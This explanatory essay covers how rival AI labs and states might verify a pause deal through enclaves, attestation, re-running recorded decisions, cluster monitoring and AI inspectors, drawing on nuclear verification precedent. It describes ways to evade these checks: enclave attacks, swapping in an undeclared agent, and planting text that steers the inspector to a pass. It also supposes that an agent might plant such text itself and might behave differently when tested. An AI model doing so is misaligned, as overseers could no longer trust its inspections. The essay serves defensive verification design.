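In September 2026, researchers from four institutions, including KU Leuven and Google, disclosed an attack called DDRop. It requires control of the server's software, brief physical access and a device costing under $200. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that the researchers took full control of protected machines on one of Intel's platforms and could forge attestations, but that the attack had a more limited effect on AMD hardware.

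The makers usually reply that enclaves were never meant to withstand physical attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no plans to fix TEE.fail, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) leaves the company's position unchanged. Both companies gave the same reply to DDRop, which a simple software patch can't fix. For two earlier attacks, Intel did point to an optional memory setting that adds some protection. In December 2025, AMD also released firmware updates for a different physical attack, described in its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, even though it considered that attack out of scope.

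Other attacks needed no physical access. In April 2026, ETH Zurich researchers showed that a malicious host could read and change protected memory on AMD machines and forge attestations, and their method worked every time. AMD has published firmware updates, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. The labs' firmware check would stop this attack if the fix works and the host can't also forge the firmware version. Another team reported that a host could infer sensitive data from a running Intel enclave. Intel replies in *TDXRay* (2026) that careful programming inside the enclave can prevent this.

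The makers' position on physical attacks is reasonable for most cloud customers, because a cloud company has little to gain from attacking one customer's machine and could lose a lot of business if anyone found out. But Lab A has a great deal to gain from attacking a machine in its own building that runs Lab B's agent.

### When a rival hosts the machine

Suppose Lab A hosts the inspection and has learned to forge attestations. Lab B receives a statement with the right measurement and B's own random number, signed with a genuine key, so it sends its agent. But Lab A's machine is running a program that copies B's weights, gives A's agent a passing verdict and signs both verdicts. B's checks all succeed. Limiting each verdict to one or two bits no longer protects B, because A has taken the weights directly.

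The labs could decide where to put the machines based on what worries them most, but every placement has a drawback. A lab that hosts the inspection of its own agent keeps its secrets in-house but can forge a pass. If the rival lab hosts that inspection instead, it can trust the result, but it can also get at the agent's weights.

Lab A may not need to be the host. It could buy any machine with a genuine chip of the right kind, extract the signing key, and use it to sign convincing statements. It would then have to pose as the agreed machine. *TEE Anchor* (2026) considers this kind of attacker. Research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden suggests that an attacker can redirect the connection. In the attack described in SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), a client verifies a legitimate server but encrypts its data for a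 malicious one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. The underlying problem is that an attestation identifies the software but not the machine's location.

The chip maker could cheat without touching the machine. *AMD SEV-SNP* lists what users of AMD's enclaves must take on trust, including that AMD built no backdoor into the silicon, keeps its root keys secure and distributes genuine certificates. A government that could compel a maker to certify a false key could forge any attestation. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American. Labs A and B might regard this risk as remote if both are American, but a Chinese lab negotiating with an American one could not.

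### Neutral sites, guards and several makers

*Attestable Audit* (2026), a later paper with a title very similar to Schnabl and colleagues', concludes that a neutral third party should host the machine. It suggests cloud companies because they tightly control access to their data centres and often keep the locations secret. But several of the largest cloud companies own stakes in AI labs or build competing models, so the labs would have to choose the host carefully.

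A neutral site helps only if the labs can tell that a statement comes from a machine there. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes that the cloud provider sign evidence from a separate security chip, which the labs then match with the enclave's own statement. *TEE Anchor* provides proof that a trusted organisation manages the machine. Both defend against Lab A using a key it extracted from a machine elsewhere. But they also require the labs to rely on the provider's honesty, which enclaves were supposed to make unnecessary.

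The labs could also guard the hardware themselves, though this is more expensive. They could pick a server at random from a dealer's stock, record the identity of its chips and install it in a room that neither lab can enter alone. Lab A then couldn't attach a device without Lab B's guards noticing. A jointly verified data centre applies the same idea on a larger scale. Picking the server at random makes it harder to tamper with that machine before delivery, but it doesn't help if the maker has put the same backdoor in every chip.

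Using chips from several makers reduces the dependence on any one of them. Schnabl and colleagues point out that running an audit on several kinds of enclave makes the result more trustworthy but the secrets less safe. Suppose each of two enclaves has an independent 10% chance of being compromised, and the deal requires both to return a pass. The chance that an attacker can forge the result is 1%, because they would have to compromise both enclaves. But a single compromised enclave can leak the weights, and the chance that at least one is compromised is 19%.

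A lab that mainly fears a false pass should therefore want several makers, while one that mainly fears theft should want a single well-guarded machine. Labs A and B fear both. A guarded machine protects against more of the known attacks, because most recent ones needed physical access. If the labs are from different countries, they may also have to use two makers and accept some extra risk of theft.

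### Splitting a secret among several enclaves

In their bargaining model, Stephenson and colleagues propose using several providers without giving each of them the whole secret. They encrypt it so that any *k* enclaves can recover it together, while *k* − 1 enclaves reveal nothing about it. A thief has to breach *k* enclaves, and each breach adds a chance of detection.

This leads to a limit on how valuable the secret can be. Let ω be its value, *p* the probability that someone detects a given breach, and *C* the penalty for each provider if the theft comes to light. Suppose *k* providers conspire. If detections are independent, all *k* breaches stay hidden with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, and each provider then gets an equal share, ω/*k*. Otherwise each pays *C* and gets nothing. The conspiracy doesn't pay if the expected gain is no greater than the expected penalty:

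(1 − *p*)ᵏ × ω/*k* ≤ (1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ) × *C*.

Multiplying both sides by *k* and dividing by (1 − *p*)ᵏ gives

ω ≤ *C* × *k*(1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ)/(1 − *p*)ᵏ.

With three enclaves and a 50% chance of detecting each breach, the thieves escape one time in eight. The limit is 3 × (7/8)/(1/8) = 21, so the secret is safe if it is worth no more than 21*C*. With a single enclave, the limit would be *C*. (Stephenson and colleagues reach the same final formula, but the inequality they print before it is a misprint. It gives the chance of detection as *p*ᵏ, which is the chance that someone detects every one of the breaches.)

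This result depends heavily on who the thief is and whether the detections are independent. The limit includes the factor of *k* because separate providers have to share what they steal. If Lab A breaches all three enclaves alone, it keeps the whole secret and incurs *C* only once, which reduces the limit to 7*C*. Independence is also doubtful. The same attack can work on more than one maker's chips, as DDRop does, and a thief who stays hidden in one enclave will probably stay hidden in the others. In the extreme case, either all three breaches are detected or none is.

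| Who breaches the three enclaves | How detection works | Limit if *p* = 0.5 | Limit if *p* = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three providers who share the gain | Independently | 21*C* | 0.045*C* |
| One rival | Independently | 7*C* | 0.015*C* |
| Three providers who share the gain | All or none | 3*C* | 0.015*C* |
| One rival | All or none | *C* | 0.005*C* |

In the last row, splitting the secret has achieved nothing, since a single enclave would have the same limit.

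The right-hand column uses the detection rate from Stephenson and colleagues' rough estimate. They also assume that larger conspiracies are more conspicuous, which raises the chance of detecting three conspirators to 4.4% and the limit to 0.138*C*. They estimate *C*, each provider's share of the future profits from selling enclaves, at about $7.5 billion, and conclude that the scheme could protect a secret worth about $1 billion. A leading lab's weights could easily be worth more than that. Lab A would have no fellow conspirators who might expose it, so the increase in detection wouldn't apply. The ETH Zurich attack also gave the protected machine no sign that the host was reading its memory, which suggests that *p* could be very low.

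Another practical difficulty is that splitting protects weights only in storage. To run the agent, an inspector has to put the weights back together in one enclave or group of connected chips, and a thief could wait until then and breach only that one. The enclaves could instead compute on their separate shares, as in secure multi-party computation, but that would bring back the very long running times that led the labs to use an enclave.

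### Whether AI agents can tell a safe enclave

If the labs send AI delegates to bargain in an enclave, the delegates have to decide how much to reveal. A language model's computation is the same on any machine, so it can judge whether it is in an enclave only from its prompt and the output of its tools. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (Bottazzi and Park, 2026) tested how ten models respond to such evidence. Each model played a seller answering a buyer's questions about an invention, and another model scored how much the seller disclosed, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything. Each of the ten models was run five times on every combination of ten inventions and four kinds of evidence, for a total of 2,000 runs.

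| What the seller's agent learned | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| It was not in an enclave | 0.303 |
| It was in an enclave, with no proof | 0.445 |
| It was in an enclave, and the attestation passed | 0.468 |
| It was in an enclave, but the attestation failed | 0.091 |

All ten models disclosed less after a failed attestation than after the bare claim. After a passing attestation, seven disclosed more than after the bare claim, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, which went from 0.237 to 0.640. The other three disclosed less, and GPT-4o's disclosure fell by about 71%. On average, a passing attestation barely increased disclosure.

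The attestations were simulated, and the experiment uses disclosure to measure confidence in the enclave, though a model might also hold back because it thinks that is good bargaining. Even so, the results are discouraging for negotiations between AI delegates. In the theory, a seller in a secure enclave should reveal everything, but sellers with a passing attestation disclosed less than half of that on average. In another experiment by the same researchers, models played Diplomacy, a board game about alliances, and players who could negotiate in a simulated enclave formed fewer and weaker alliances.

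Lab A could exploit the models' trust in unverified claims by telling B's delegate that it is in an enclave when it isn't. Instead of relying on the delegate's judgement, Lab B should have an ordinary program on its own computers check the signature and measurement, and release the secrets only if both are right. The delegate then has no secrets to reveal until the check has passed, and B can instruct it to speak freely afterwards.

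## Making sure the inspector examines the real system

Even an excellent inspector on a secure machine can't stop Lab A from submitting an agent that holds back and then putting a different one in charge of its cluster the next day.

A pass protects Lab B only if three claims are true:

1. The inspector examined a particular set of weights and instructions.
2. Those weights and instructions now control Lab A's cluster.
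3. Nothing else can start a run there.

The enclave can confirm that it inspected the right files by checking them against their hashes. Lab B also needs evidence from Lab A's data centre, for as long as the deal lasts, that the agent in use is the one that was inspected. Showing that nothing else is in use is hardest, because Lab B would have to account for every chip. It would have to look for runs that an engineer could start by typing a command, as well as for a second agent.

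Baker and colleagues divide the problem similarly and add the search for hidden data centres. They argue that a set of checks is about as strong as its weakest part, because a cheat will choose the route with the lowest risk. Suppose the labs would catch 98% of cheating agents at inspection and 90% of swapped agents, but only 40% of undeclared runs. A cheat would then choose undeclared runs and escape detection 60% of the time. That rate is too high for even the mildest version of the labs' deal, and a better inspector wouldn't lower it.

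### Linking the inspected agent to the one in use

Some companies that sell access to AI models already seem to run a different model from the one the customer requested. The customer receives only text, so the seller can save money by running a cheaper version. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a test of 31 commercial services that offered Llama models, in which 11 produced outputs that did not fit the original weights.

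A hash doesn't prevent this, because Lab A could attach the inspected agent's hash to orders from any other agent. The labs could instead run the agent itself in an enclave. The enclave would check the weights and instructions against their hashes and sign every order the agent gave, and the scheduler would ignore unsigned orders. Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether the outputs of its production systems come from a specific set of weights. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers, says that proving which model version is running is achievable with current methods.

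According to the same report, current enclaves are typically unsuitable for running the largest models at scale, and attestation from a data centre that a hostile state controls is unlikely to be enough on its own. Lab A would be in a similar position to that state, because it would have months of physical access to the machines that run its agent.

### Re-running recorded decisions

Lab B can get separate evidence by checking the agent's past decisions. Lab A records every request its agent receives and every reply. A trusted machine later loads the inspected weights, repeats some of the computations and compares the results with the recorded replies.

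Rounding may make the results differ even if Lab A is honest. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, cite a test in which a large model produced 80 different outputs in 1,000 runs on the same input, even though it was set to always pick its most likely token. Models also usually choose tokens partly at random. The software adds random noise to the model's score for each possible token and outputs the token with the highest total.

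DiFR removes this second source of variation by having both sides use the same random seed, the number from which the software generates the noise. The checker can then compute, for each token,

δ = (total for the token the checker would choose) − (total for the token on record).

Suppose Lab A's agent recorded "approve" where the checker would choose "refuse". If the totals are 8.31 for "refuse" and 8.30 for "approve", the gap of 0.01 is probably due to rounding. If "approve" has a total of only 2.00, the gap is 6.31, and the inspected agent almost certainly didn't write it. In tests, over 98% of tokens matched exactly. With 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly distinguish a model from a copy with its weights compressed to 4 bits.

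Comparing activations alone doesn't prove that the inspected agent wrote the reply. Lab A could have another agent write it, run the inspected agent over the finished text and record the activations. Those activations would match on a re-run, even though the inspected agent chose none of the words. The shared seed greatly limits Lab A's ability to do this.

DiFR's main tests covered compressed weights, software faults and wrong settings. An agent that Lab A had fine-tuned to differ from the agreed one only on requests for large runs might be harder to detect in ordinary records. Lab B would need to re-run the decisions where the two agents differ.

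Random sampling may miss those decisions. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate that 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of exposing a party that falsifies 0.1% of its records, however many records there are. But one approval is enough to break the labs' deal, and if it is one record in a million, 3,200 checks have only a 0.3% chance of including it. The labs should therefore re-run every approval of a job above, say, a tenth of the limit, and sample only the approvals of smaller jobs.

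Re-running also exposes secrets. *ReplayAudit* (2026), which checks outsourced fine-tuning, currently reveals the model states and data batches that the auditor replays. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests using a data centre that both sides trust, which would ideally report only whether the declared work was correct.

Zero-knowledge proofs would avoid the need for such a place, and proving only a sample of the replies reduces the heavy computation they require. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft on verification between rival states, considers a cluster of 200,000 chips serving a 13-billion-parameter model. With another 100 chips producing proofs, a day without a failed proof would show with 95% confidence that no more than 0.028% of the replies were false. The draft estimates that a model 100 times as large would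 need ten times as many chips for the same assurance. Each proof must also be tied to the right model, as in *VRMaaS* (2026), where a provider can't pass off a proof computed with one set of weights as a proof for a different set.

### When the agent changes after a pass

Lab A will have honest reasons to update its agent within six months. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a possible rule that would let parties deploy only approved models and scaffolds (the software around a model that supplies its tools and instructions). Any fine-tuning would then require a new inspection, which could burden an honest lab. If each inspection had a 10% false-alarm rate, four updates would have a 34% chance of producing at least one false alarm, so Lab A should combine its updates where it can.

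Some changes need less scrutiny. *Same Model, Different People* (2026), a paper on fairness audits, recommends reopening an audit after a change to the chips, their drivers or the numerical precision. The old audit stands only if the auditor can process its records again and get the same decisions. That rule seems sensible for a new driver but would be unsafe for new weights, since Lab A could train the new agent to repeat the old agent's answers and behave differently elsewhere.

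Lab A could also change its agent's instructions without editing a file. An engineer might send the agent a message saying that the pause has ended and that it should start a large run. The record must therefore include everything the agent reads. If Lab A leaves out the message, the agent will probably refuse the run when the checker repeats the decision, and its answer won't match the recorded one.

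Repeat visits can expose a swap that lasts for a while, provided Lab A doesn't know when they will happen. If Lab A used another agent on 30 of the 180 days, six visits on independently chosen random days would have a 67% chance of including at least one of those days, and twelve would have an 89% chance. But Lab A needs the other agent for only a few minutes to start a run. Visitors should also look at what the cluster is doing, because a large run continues for weeks.

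### Undeclared copies

Many checks on model providers assume that the provider cheats to save money. In *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026), the provider must commit to a record of the model's internal features before it learns what the checker will examine. The provider could still serve a cheaper model and run the promised one only to produce the record, but it would save nothing. Lab A would willingly pay to run both. It could have the inspected agent answer every recorded request while an undeclared copy with different instructions controlled the cluster.

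To detect the copy, Lab B has to examine the whole cluster. Cankaya and colleagues propose a gateway that hashes all the data entering and leaving a data centre. Lab B receives only the hashes, while Lab A keeps the data and must produce, in a secure facility, any parts Lab B later asks about. The gateway also removes hidden signals from the timing and headers of messages. Passive optical splitters let each side check the other's equipment, so neither has to trust a processor the other supplied.

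The gateway doesn't stop a secret run, but it makes the results hard to take out or use. If Lab A trained a forbidden model and used it to serve customers, a checker re-running the customers' requests on the declared models would get different replies. The design assumes that guards or sensors prevent any connection that bypasses the gateway.

Lab B could also ask Lab A to prove that a machine's memory holds nothing undeclared. samdorey's *Memory Wipes* describes a method in which the machine fills its memory with values computed from a number that B supplies. B then asks for values from random locations and allows too little time to recompute them or fetch them from elsewhere. Wiping one tray of Nvidia's GB200 chips would take an estimated 43 minutes, or over 24 hours if B wants the disks wiped too. Lab A would have to wipe connected machines at the same time, because otherwise it could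 move a hidden agent between them. The team expects to leave less than 1 GiB unwiped, which is much too small for a leading model's weights but large enough for another set of instructions.

Measuring electricity is less intrusive. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) compares the current a chip draws with recordings of declared work. In one run, this check flagged all of one kind of work that was missing from the recordings, but it couldn't completely separate declared work from a hidden job sharing the chip. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) tests methods for distinguishing training from ordinary use of a model. These methods were less reliable against new forms of evasion than on new models.

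A forbidden run is easier to find than the order that started it because the run is so much larger. If it took up 10% of the cluster's chip-hours, a random sample of 30 chip-hours would have a 96% chance of including part of it. For each sampled chip-hour, Lab A would have to identify the declared job and let a checker re-run part of that job.

If the labs could do all this perfectly, they would have less need to predict what an agent will do, because B would soon see any forbidden run. An inspector would still be useful for checks before a run begins, when B can avoid falling behind at all, and for judging what a recorded job was for. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* envisages inspector agents for this kind of judgement.

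### How Agentic Witnessing works

Rowstron's Agentic Witnessing is the most fully described system in which the inspector itself looks for evidence. It has three AI agents. The Prover controls the private files, the Verifier asks about them, and the Auditor reads them and answers. In an inspection of Lab A, the Prover corresponds to Lab A, the Verifier to Lab B, and the Auditor to the joint inspector.

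1. The Prover signs a ticket that limits the session, for instance to 40 questions and 50 requests for information per question.
2. It starts the Auditor in an enclave, hashes every file and signs the list of hashes. It can't change a file after this without the Auditor noticing.
3. The Verifier breaks a broad question into simple ones and chooses each in light of the earlier answers.
4. The Auditor lists, searches and reads the Prover's files. If a file doesn't match its hash, the audit stops with an error.
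5. After each exchange, both sides update a running hash and sign it.
6. The Auditor gives its one-word answer, which the Prover countersigns. The Verifier gets a signed certificate. At the end of the session, the Auditor encrypts a detailed report of its reasoning so that only the Prover can open it.

The running hash starts from the file hashes and the ticket. After exchange *i*, it becomes

*H*ᵢ = hash(*H*ᵢ₋₁, request *i*, reply *i*).

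Each hash depends on the one before, so nobody can alter an early reply without changing every later hash. Rowstron used two formal verification tools to check the protocol, including against a Prover that presents two versions of the same file. These checks are good evidence that the record is hard to falsify, but they don't show that the Auditor will understand what it reads.

To test that, Rowstron chose 21 published computer science papers with public code and treated the code as private. The system judged that the code implemented the paper in 18 cases, partly implemented it in two and did not implement it in one. In 19 cases, it found good evidence that the paper's results came from the code. The other five answers were unexpected but seemed correct when a person checked them. One repository, for instance, lacked the main parts of the system it was supposed to contain. Rowstron then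 repeated each audit with a wrong paper, chosen at random from the other 20, and the system answered "no" to both questions every time.

A coding tool with full access to the files agreed with all the answers about the correct papers' contents and results. It disputed 11 of the 63 answers about things like code quality, three of them only for their reasoning. But the tool used the same model as the Auditor, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, so it may have shared some of the Auditor's mistakes.

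A random wrong paper is also an easy test, because it describes a completely different system, while Lab A's honest and cheating agents might differ by one sentence. Rowstron's audit of the system's own code is closer to that problem. The Auditor noticed that the code did not yet have the limits on the number of questions that an early draft of the paper described.

The prototype gave the private files much less protection than the full design would. The test computer's processor had no suitable enclave, so Rowstron emulated one, along with its attestation. The Auditor also sent what it read to Google's Gemini over the internet. Google competes with both Lab A and Lab B, so they could hardly send it their agents' instructions. Even a real enclave would have attested only to the program that called Gemini, so Lab B would have had no proof of which model judged the files. Rowstron expects enclaves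 for graphics chips to solve this eventually.

Even an attested Auditor sees only the files that the Prover offers. The hashes show that those files stayed the same during the audit, but Lab A could still run something else. The labs could reduce this risk by letting the inspector query the live scheduler about which jobs are running and which agent approved them. Since Lab A could also falsify those answers, the inspector would have to compare them with independent evidence, such as the gateway's hashes.

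### Text that tries to sway the inspector

Lab A could put text in its files that tells the inspector to return a pass. The inspector has to read the files, and an agent's instructions are a particularly good place to hide such text because they are already orders to an AI. The inspector has to work out which orders are meant for Lab A's agent and which for itself.

The labs' draft plan limits the damage that planted text can do, because an ordinary program adds up the total from the mock requests, and no message to the inspector can change that total. Planted text could still affect the inspector's judgement of the agent's instructions and responses, though choosing the inspector at random makes that harder.

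Rowstron relies mainly on the record instead. Any text Lab A plants must be in place before the audit starts, and the text's hash goes into the signed list. If the inspector reads the text, that exchange becomes part of the running hash, which Lab A must countersign to receive its pass. Lab B can also ask the inspector whether the files contain any attempt to influence it, though an inspector already influenced by the text may answer "no".

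However, Lab A keeps the transcript and the only key to the detailed report. If Lab B becomes suspicious, it has to get A or a court to open these records. If A claims to have lost them, B's hashes can't reveal what they contained. The signed plan should therefore require Lab A to keep the full record and treat a failure to produce it as a breach. The labs could then inspect the old files again with newer models, so any text Lab A wrote to fool the original inspector would also have to fool future ones.

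### Four ways Lab A could cheat on its inputs

| What Lab A does | Check that would reveal it | How Lab A might still escape |
|---|---|---|
| Submits a docile agent and runs the cluster with another | Re-run recorded approvals with the inspected weights | Record only the docile agent's work and hide the other |
| Leaves out a file of extra instructions that the agent loads later | Compare the files the running agent opens with the signed list | Send the instructions as a message and delete it from the record |
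| Retrains the agent after it passes | Compare its hash on unannounced visits | Restore the old weights before each visit |
| Plants text that steers the inspector towards a pass | Open the signed record and repeat the inspection with a different model | Write text that fools both models |

Lab B should combine the checks, since some ways of evading one would expose Lab A to another. For example, if Lab A hides the cheating agent's work, it still has to explain the chip-hours that the resulting run uses. If it deletes a message, the re-run decision won't match the recorded one.

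### Whether later punishment deters cheating

A signed record does not prevent cheating by itself. Rowstron considers this acceptable in many settings because the audited party could face legal or contractual consequences. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* applies a rule from cryptography that parties who want to cheat secretly are deterred if the probability of detection times the penalty exceeds the expected gain. With a 50% chance of detection, the penalty would have to exceed 4 points in the mildest version of the labs' dilemma, and 194 points in a version where a lone cheater wins 100.

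This kind of deterrence works better against cheating that continues for a long time. If Lab A hides a second agent and has an independent 2% chance of being caught each day, it has a 97% chance of being caught within six months. Planted text only has to work once, and if Lab B doesn't discover it until after Lab A has won the race, there may be no penalty left that Lab A would care about.

A state is harder to punish than a company because no court can reliably enforce a penalty against it. Other states could retaliate, but they would first want to be sure it had cheated. A failed hash comparison can result from faulty hardware, and a government could blame planted text on a careless engineer. The record is much more useful if the parties have agreed in advance how to investigate a mismatch.

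Lab A's agent might also plant the text without the lab's knowledge, for instance in notes that the inspector will read. The lab would suffer the penalty, so the penalty would deter the agent only if the agent cared about the lab's losses or about what the lab would do to it or its successors. An agent that expected Lab A to replace it next month might have little to lose. Lab A would therefore have its own reason to search its files for planted text before it signs the list of hashes.

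## Using a joint inspector between rival states

If Lab A is American and Lab B is Chinese, a deal between the two companies probably won't be enough. Either government could order its lab to cheat, so both governments would have to join the pause. Nuclear negotiators have faced a similar problem, because an inspector must confirm that a warhead is real without learning how it works. The device engineers designed for this has a lot in common with a joint inspector.

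### A red or green light for a warhead

Suppose a country, known as the host, has promised to dismantle a warhead. Visiting inspectors want to confirm that the object in the container is a real warhead and not a dummy. The host can't just open the container, even for people it trusts. NORSAR (2012), a Norwegian research foundation, points out that unrestricted access would reveal national secrets and breach both sides' obligations under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

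An information barrier avoids this problem. A detector takes readings from the object, and the barrier compares them with criteria both sides agreed on beforehand. It then shows only a pass or fail, for instance as a green or red light.

*Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) explains that the criteria for recognizing a real warhead, a list of attributes that real warheads share, may themselves be secret. Inspectors can instead compare the object with a template, a warhead that both sides accept as genuine, but every result then depends on that warhead being genuine. The fine-tuning test of Kane and colleagues has the same weakness because it needs an honest agent for comparison.

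Each side also has to trust the barrier. The inspectors authenticate the device to gain confidence that it is genuine and that its light shows the correct result. The host certifies it to gain confidence that it is safe to use near a weapon and doesn't store or transmit secrets. It is hard to do both, because whoever handles the device last could have altered it.

*Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) describes how New START, a US–Russian arms treaty, handled inspection equipment. Inspectors who brought their own had to send it to the host country 30 days ahead. The host could spend up to eight hours partly dismantling it while an inspector watched, and stored it between uses in a facility the host controlled. Authentication was much more limited, partly because the treaty's measurements were limited. Measuring warheads directly would require stricter authentication.

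Certifying that a joint inspector will leak little is easier than certifying that its answers are right, because the limit on its answers also limits what it can leak, while no comparable safeguard guarantees correctness.

### What Britain and Norway tried

In 2007, Britain and Norway began working together on an information barrier that would be robust, simple and fairly cheap. Britain has nuclear weapons and Norway doesn't, so the project couldn't use real weapon material. According to the UK government's *UK arms control verification programme*, the team used cobalt-60, a radioactive substance that reveals no information about warheads.

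The two countries also rehearsed inspections. Slides published by Japan's atomic energy agency (JAEA, 2016) show that Norway first played Torland, a nuclear-armed state, while British inspectors represented Luvania, which had no nuclear weapons. Luvania visited Torland in 2008 and monitored the dismantlement of a mock weapon in 2009. In 2010 the countries swapped roles, so that each experienced the other's worries.

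The 2010 exercise began with a day of negotiation. The hosts wanted to supply and operate all the equipment themselves for security reasons. They got this in return for agreeing to random selection and a confirmatory inspection, according to the UK government (2012).

Random selection is a simple way to authenticate equipment that the other side built. Suppose the host supplies ten identical devices. The inspectors pick one at random for the measurement and four others to take home and dismantle. If the host has rigged two of the ten, the inspectors have a 2/10 chance of measuring with a rigged device and then a 5/9 chance of not dismantling the other. The host therefore cheats undetected about 11% of the time, and rigging more or fewer devices wouldn't improve its odds.

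Britain and Norway are allies, so neither had much reason to cheat. Their exercises are better evidence that two governments can agree on procedures than that those procedures would stop a determined opponent.

### Where a neural network differs

Random selection does not protect against a backdoor in an inspector's weights, because every copy has the same weights. Dismantling a copy does not reveal much either, because even a thorough search of the weights can miss a well-made backdoor. Random selection is still useful for choosing the servers the inspector runs on.

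Even ordinary electronics may be too complicated for rival states to trust. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) notes that nobody can yet completely inspect digital circuits whose parts are smaller than a thousandth of a millimetre. Its experiment used an analog barrier instead, which is simpler to check. In tests, the barrier cleared genuine samples of highly enriched uranium and rejected a fake made of depleted uranium. States can't build a joint inspector this way, because no simple analog circuit can read an agent's instructions and judge what the agent would do.

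Unlike a warhead, an AI agent could also recognise a test and behave differently, or run in a second building at the same time. An information barrier measures what an object is made of today, but the joint inspector has to predict what an agent will do over the next six months.

### What the main proposals expect of AI inspectors

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes the closest equivalent to a joint inspector for states, an "evaluations bot". Two countries would design an AI system together and have it test each other's models in a data centre that both trust. The bot could adapt its attacks during testing. Because both countries helped design it, each could believe that it was competent and had no backdoor for leaking secrets.

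The report dates from November 2024. It assumes that governments badly want an agreement and that anyone who cheats will have a state's resources. It gives rough estimates of how feasible each component is and how long it would take to develop.

| Component | Feasibility | Time from November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff | High | Under 1 year |
| AI systems that work on secret data, such as the evaluations bot | Medium | 1–4 years |
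| Enclaves for evaluating models | Medium | 1–4 years |
| Better science of evaluation | Medium | 1–5 years |
| A data centre that both sides trust | Medium | 1–6 years |
| Models that refuse to help break international agreements | Medium | 1–100 years, with a question mark |

Two years later, the prototypes by Rowstron and Rinberg suggest that the estimate for AI systems was about right for the software. The hardware looks further behind, given the recent attacks on enclaves. In March 2026, MIRI wrote that AI capabilities were still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them, but that evaluators might catch up if an agreement slowed AI progress. A pause would therefore make later inspections easier, but the governments would want the first inspection before they paused.

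The same report describes a cheaper, one-sided inspector for monitoring how a country uses its models. Country X writes a classifier that Country Y must run on all of its models' inputs and outputs. The classifier can report only "permitted" or "not permitted", and Y can't study how it classifies them. It would take an estimated one to two years to develop, and its estimated running cost is below 10% of the cost of the models it monitors.

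This classifier could be quite inaccurate and still useful, because serious violations would probably take many queries. If it had an independent 90% chance of missing each forbidden query, it would still have a 99.5% chance of catching at least one of 50. This reasoning doesn't apply to Lab A's agent, which needs to start only one run.

Baker and colleagues compare three ways to carry out technical checks between states. Fixed programs are the most predictable, but their designers must foresee every situation. Human auditors can design new tests in response to what they find, but they learn secrets in the process. States could limit what the auditors see, or physically isolate volunteer auditors for the duration. AI auditors can also adapt, and the states can wipe their memories afterwards. Baker and colleagues were unsure when AI auditors would be capable and reliable enough, so they designed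 their protocols to work with fixed programs alone.

AI agents have become much more capable since then, and the main doubt now is whether they are reliable when someone tries to fool them. Starting from fixed programs still seems wise. The labs' draft plan uses them for exact calculations. A treaty could extend this approach by listing which claims depend on the AI inspector, so that both governments know which ones they could no longer rely on if it proved untrustworthy.

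Little money had gone into the underlying technology. Baker and colleagues report that one leading approach, which attaches secure monitoring processors to AI chips, received $4.1 million in grants in 2024. They expected a further $2–10 million for a wider group of hardware projects. Most of the research problems on their list received little or no attention in early 2025.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) focuses on where the checks would run. It proposes installing special-purpose verification hardware in ordinary data centres and building a separate, mutually verified data centre for computations on private data. Despite deliberately pessimistic assumptions, it concludes that states could verify compliance with rules on AI development in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. It considers today's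 enclaves adequate for low-sensitivity data at a limited scale, but says states would have to invest heavily in security before handling extremely sensitive data. An agent that controls a country's largest cluster would surely require that investment.

MIRI's design in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* uses signed hashes and random samples of the hashed data, and is meant to avoid relying on any chip that both sides must trust. Its example treaty allows only approved models, even for use inside the organisation that built them, and bans certain uses, such as covert influence campaigns. A fixed program could check a model's hash against an approved one, but deciding whether a set of messages amounts to a covert campaign takes judgement, so an AI inspector would be more useful there. The inspector would still need somewhere to read the samples, and the rival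 would have to believe its answer.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Neither government has publicly endorsed a joint AI inspector, and nothing they have announced would let one examine the other's models.

In September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November. Trump also said the US led by at least a year and was "not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. On November 10, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) notes that Bessent did not say whether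 the incident channel was working yet.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen later that month. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. But no written statement from the talks includes this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The promise would be hard to check. According to the Oxford report, detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons are likely to face severe political obstacles, whereas data centres are large and stay in one place. The next summit is due in mid-December at the G20 meeting in Miami.

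*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends limiting talks to an exchange of technical practices on narrow shared risks, without arms-control-style negotiations. That would leave no deal for an inspector to check. The exchange could still prepare for a deal, because two countries that had compared their tests for dangerous behaviour would find it easier to write a common question for an inspector later.

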